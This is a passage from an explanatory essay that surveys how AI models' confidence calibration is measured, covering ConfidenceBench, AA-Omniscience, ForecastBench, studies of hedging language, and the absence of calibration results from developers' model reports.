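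*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) used a similar approach to test what 16 small models had retained from training. Its main dataset has 7,731 facts, each with a list of possible answers. For a fact about where someone died, the model scores "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", "Balach Marri died in Iran" and so on. The most likely sentence counts as the model's answer, and that sentence's share of the probability counts as the model's confidence.

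Most of the models were overconfident on this measure. Calibration improved when Kissling and colleagues phrased each fact in five ways and averaged the confidence in an answer, counting it as zero for any phrasing that produced a different answer. If three phrasings gave Afghanistan at 90% and two gave Iran, the confidence in Afghanistan would be 54%. One version of this method reduced OPT-6.7B's average calibration gap from 0.154 to 0.024.

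Averaging over phrasings therefore better predicts whether the model is right. This doesn't show that the model misused its evidence in forming its original confidence, because the researchers compared the answers with a list of facts and not with what each model had read. A model might have seen a fact hundreds of times, never, or only in a mistaken version.

### ConfidenceBench

The more recent *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, with 50 in each of four categories: spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times, choosing one of four options and stating its confidence as a probability from 0 to 100.

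The first author wrote all the questions without help from a language model, and the team keeps them private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that models had failed, while this paper describes no such filter. But outsiders can't check the questions or the answer key, and one person's choices determine what the average represents.

The table shows some of the results. The last column, calculated from each accuracy figure, gives the Brier score the model would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

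| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two best models and the human volunteer have almost the same Brier score, but for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview benefited most from its high accuracy. The volunteer made more mistakes but was better at telling which answers were likely to be wrong, so varying confidence between answers improved the volunteer's score by 0.103, compared with 0.079 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.040 for Gemini. The human result comes from only one person, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it is weak evidence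 about people in general.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also compare the models with someone who guesses at random and always states 25%, whose expected Brier score is 0.1875. Five models scored worse than this. The comparison is misleading, because a random guesser has an advantage under the Brier score. Its answers are so reliably bad that their outcomes vary less than those of a model that is right two-thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than the random guesser, yet its answers were far more accurate and its confidence contained real information about which ones were right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence, on the other hand, was worse than useless at face value, since the model would have scored much better by stating 55% every time.

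The standards differ most clearly on the "unknowable" questions. The better models tended to state 25% confidence on these, as if choosing at random, but were right far more often, so the researchers call them underconfident. If a model has no information about the kiosk, 25% is the confidence its evidence supports, and any extra successes are luck. If it has information about which colours are common for kiosks in Madrid, its evidence supports a higher figure, and 25% is too low by either standard.

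The score can't distinguish between these explanations. The human volunteer got 28% of the unknowable questions right, which suggests that the answers were not obvious, although the models may have had more information about what is typical. The instructions may also have affected the score, since they defined 25 as a random guess among four options. A model that applied this definition literally might state 25% whenever it had no specific memory of the fact.

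Refusals cause a smaller problem. Some models declined to quote the books, mostly because of copyright, and the researchers counted each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would have made models that refuse hard questions look better than they are. But this rule treats a model that chooses not to quote a book as if it didn't know the answer, and GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer to 18.7% of the questions.

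### Hallucination and abstention scores

Some evaluations infer a model's confidence only from whether it answers. The AA-Omniscience index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. Under the abstention rule, this scoring favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. The Behavioral Alignment Score applies the same idea to every threshold.

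Evaluators may also publish a hallucination rate, which can mean wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. For example, accuracy alone wouldn't show that o4-mini has a much higher hallucination rate on SimpleQA than GPT-5-mini, which declined more than half of the questions.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model didn't get right. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other ten wrongly has a rate of 100%, because it declined none of the ten it missed. A model that answers ten questions, all wrongly, and declines the other 90 has a rate of only 10%. If the first model's evidence supported 90% confidence in each answer, it was right to answer every question under the index's scoring, and its ten errors were to be expected.

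Under these scores, a model can use the penalty for wrong answers to judge when a question is worth answering. But grading depends only on whether the answer is correct, so a fabricated answer loses as many points as a wrong answer that three sources supported. A developer who wants to know why a model lost points has to look at the evidence behind each error.

Tests with unanswerable questions depart further from the usual method. AbstentionBench (2025), as ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe it, covers many kinds of question that a model should decline to answer, and its results suggest that training models to reason can make them worse at declining. When a question leaves out a necessary fact, the correct response is "I can't tell", and the test-maker can establish this by reading the question. The answer key then records what the available information supports, which is the basis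 of the evidence-relative standard. This works only in the extreme case where the information supports no answer at all.

### Questions about the future

Forecasting tests ask about events that have not happened yet, so they don't use an existing answer key. ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the models respond. This means that models can't have memorised the answers and nobody can select questions because models got them wrong. Later events determine the scores, so the test applies nearly the same outcome-based standard that Brier used for weather forecasts.

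The drawback is that luck plays a larger part. If the available evidence gives each of many events a 70% chance, and one forecaster states 70% while another states 80%, the better forecaster's expected advantage in Brier score reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. Political and economic questions often depend on one another, as when one election settles twenty of them, so a test may need far more than 340.

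Forecasting tests can also compare models with skilled people on the same questions. Suppose a group of experienced forecasters gives an event a 30% chance and a model gives it 90%. The disagreement is a reason to doubt the model's forecast before the outcome is known, and it remains one even if the event happens. The group's figure is only an estimate of what the evidence supports, because its members may share a bias or lack information that the model has. But averaged over many questions, the group's forecasts give an evaluator some idea of how much uncertainty was unavoidable.

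A calibration result from forecasting questions may not hold for ordinary factual questions. People usually know that the answer to a question about next year's election is uncertain, but nothing in a question about when a bridge opened signals uncertainty. A model could make cautious forecasts and still be overconfident about a date it recalls unreliably.

### Tests of faithfulness

Faithfulness tests compare a model's stated confidence with its intrinsic confidence, regardless of whether the answer is right. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied the hedges that models use instead of numbers, such as "I think" or "it is likely". They tested 13 models on 11 datasets and allowed for the possibility that a model uses a hedge differently from people. If a model consistently used "perhaps" to mean it was very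 sure, for example, readers could still learn what it meant.

To estimate the model's internal confidence in a sentence, the researchers sampled more answers to the same question and had another model check whether they contradicted the sentence:

$$\text{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of contradicting answers}}{K}$$

Here $s$ is the sentence and $K$ is the number of extra answers. If two of ten extra answers contradict the sentence, its confidence is 80%. Liu and Cohan then averaged the confidence of all the sentences in which a model used a particular hedge, and tested whether that average predicted the model's confidence the next time it used the hedge.

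The predictions were fairly good within a dataset but worse across datasets. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. A reader who had learned what "probably" means in GPT-5's answers on one subject could therefore be badly wrong about what it means on another. For 12 of the 13 models, hedges tended to go with higher internal confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.70. This suggests that the meaning of a hedge shifts with the difficulty of the subject.

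A model can have a small error even when its hedges are uninformative. Gemini 3.1 Pro had errors of only 0.08 and 0.12, among the lowest in the study, partly because its different hedges all went with nearly the same level of confidence. Its ordering of hedges from least to most confident also changed considerably between datasets, with an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.83 for GPT-5. High correlations can be misleading too. Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 0.86 but fell to 0.39 when only hedged sentences were counted, because the model was much better at deciding whether to hedge than at choosing between hedges.

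These results suggest that the tested models fall short of one half of Anthropic's norm, though Claude was not among the models in the main results, and sampling agreement only approximates internal confidence. The results don't address the other half, because a model that had absorbed a popular misconception would pass if it repeated it without hedging in every sample.

Evaluators can test whether a model's confidence follows its evidence by changing who appears to have given an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2026 experiment in which models trained to follow instructions were significantly more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. If the change of speaker gives the model no new evidence about the answer, its confidence should stay the same. The experimenter doesn't need to know whether the answer is true. However,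 some difference could be reasonable, since users may know things the model doesn't.

### Calibration in developers' own reports

Developers rarely publish any of these measurements when they release a model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models or model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. None includes calibration, although all nine include results from dozens of capability and safety tests. The two researchers name the GPT-4 report as a notable earlier exception.

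The review is meant as an illustration rather than a complete survey, and it may have missed isolated cases. It also doesn't cover the newest models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists later releases, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The review is good evidence that developers habitually left calibration out of their reports up to the middle of 2026, but it can't establish that every later report does the same.

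The omission is especially awkward for Anthropic, which promises to be open, including in its system cards, about ways Claude falls short of the constitution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is one of the nine models in the review. Outsiders have measured its calibration in ConfidenceBench, where it had an ECE of 0.096 and a Brier score of 0.145.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result and every major leaderboard to include a calibration score. They point out that this would usually be easy, because most benchmarks already judge whether each answer is correct. Publishing these scores would clearly be better than publishing none, but it would make the outcome-based standard even more dominant. Each score would also reflect the errors and choice of questions in the underlying benchmark.

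### How the evaluations compare

The table sets these evaluations beside three from earlier sections.

| Evaluation | Confidence signal | Source of truth | Choice of questions | Metric | Standard applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues, main tests | Token probabilities, P(True) | Answer key | Existing tests | Calibration curves | Outcome-based |
| GPT-4 report | Token probabilities | Answer key | Multiple-choice test | Calibration plots | Outcome-based |
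| Kissling and colleagues | Probabilities of listed answers | List of facts | 7,731 facts | Calibration gap, Brier score | Outcome-based |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Stated number | Answer key | 200 questions by one author | Brier score, ECE | Outcome-based |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Stated number | Answer key | Questions that models failed | RMS error | Outcome-based |
| AA-Omniscience | Answering or declining | Answer key | Factual questions | Points with a penalty | Prospective rule, outcome-based marks |
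| ForecastBench | Stated probability | Later events | Unresolved when asked | Brier score | Outcome-based |
| LifeEval | Stated number | Life tables | One task at several levels of difficulty | Gap from the known probability | Close to evidence-relative |
| CoherenceBench, coherence tests | Stated number, sampling agreement | The model's other answers | Related questions | Broken rules of probability | Coherence |
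| Liu and Cohan | Hedging words | Repeated answers | 11 datasets | Error in predicted confidence | Faithfulness |

Six of the ten are entirely outcome-based, and five of those six use a key or list of facts prepared in advance. The abstention index also relies on a key. The ten are only a selection, but the usual metrics (ECE, the Brier score and AUROC) also require someone to mark each answer right or wrong. This suggests that evaluators mostly apply the outcome-based standard, using an answer key as a proxy for the truth.

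The exceptions avoid the answer key but have other limitations. LifeEval has a known probability for each guess only because its questions concern a subject with official statistics. The coherence tests can reveal conflicting confidence levels but not which one is wrong. Faithfulness tests check whether a model's words match its repeated answers, without testing whether either fits the evidence. None of the ten evaluations measures how well a model weighed ordinary documents whose reliability it had to judge for itself, which is the most natural reading of Anthropic's phrase about evidence and sound reasoning.

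### Reading a score as a sign of how a model handles evidence

A model's score on a single question, such as one in the style of ConfidenceBench about the fifth word of a chapter, does not show whether the model judged its evidence well. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in a word that the answer key marks wrong, which gives a squared error of 0.81. The model may have had a vague memory of the page and trusted it too much, in which case it misjudged its evidence. Or it may have remembered the exact text of another edition in which the chapter starts differently. Its confidence would then be well supported, unless it had reason to think that editions differ.

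A whole set of results makes it easier to tell the two explanations apart, because they predict different patterns. If the model overrates vague memories, its errors should be spread over many books and become less frequent when it can look at the page. If it learned a different edition, the errors should cluster in books whose editions differ. Readers can't see these patterns if an evaluator publishes only the average score.

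A good average can also hide whether a model adjusts its confidence to the evidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a helpful passage in the prompt and gets 90 right, then answers 100 similar questions without a passage and gets 50 right. If it states 70% confidence every time, its expected calibration error (ECE) over all 200 answers is 0. The ECE would also be 0 if it stated 90% with the passages and 50% without them, but only then would its confidence reflect the evidence it had. Publishing separate results for the two conditions would reveal the difference without further testing.

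Part of a model's evidence comes from its training data, where an evaluator can't easily add or remove a passage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that evaluators should eventually supplement calibration with attribution, which tries to identify the training examples that most influenced an answer. They consider attribution methods less mature than calibration metrics. If attribution traced a confident error to a dozen independent encyclopedias, the confidence would be much easier to defend than if it led to one anonymous post. But a text can make a model more likely to give an answer without being a good reason to believe it.
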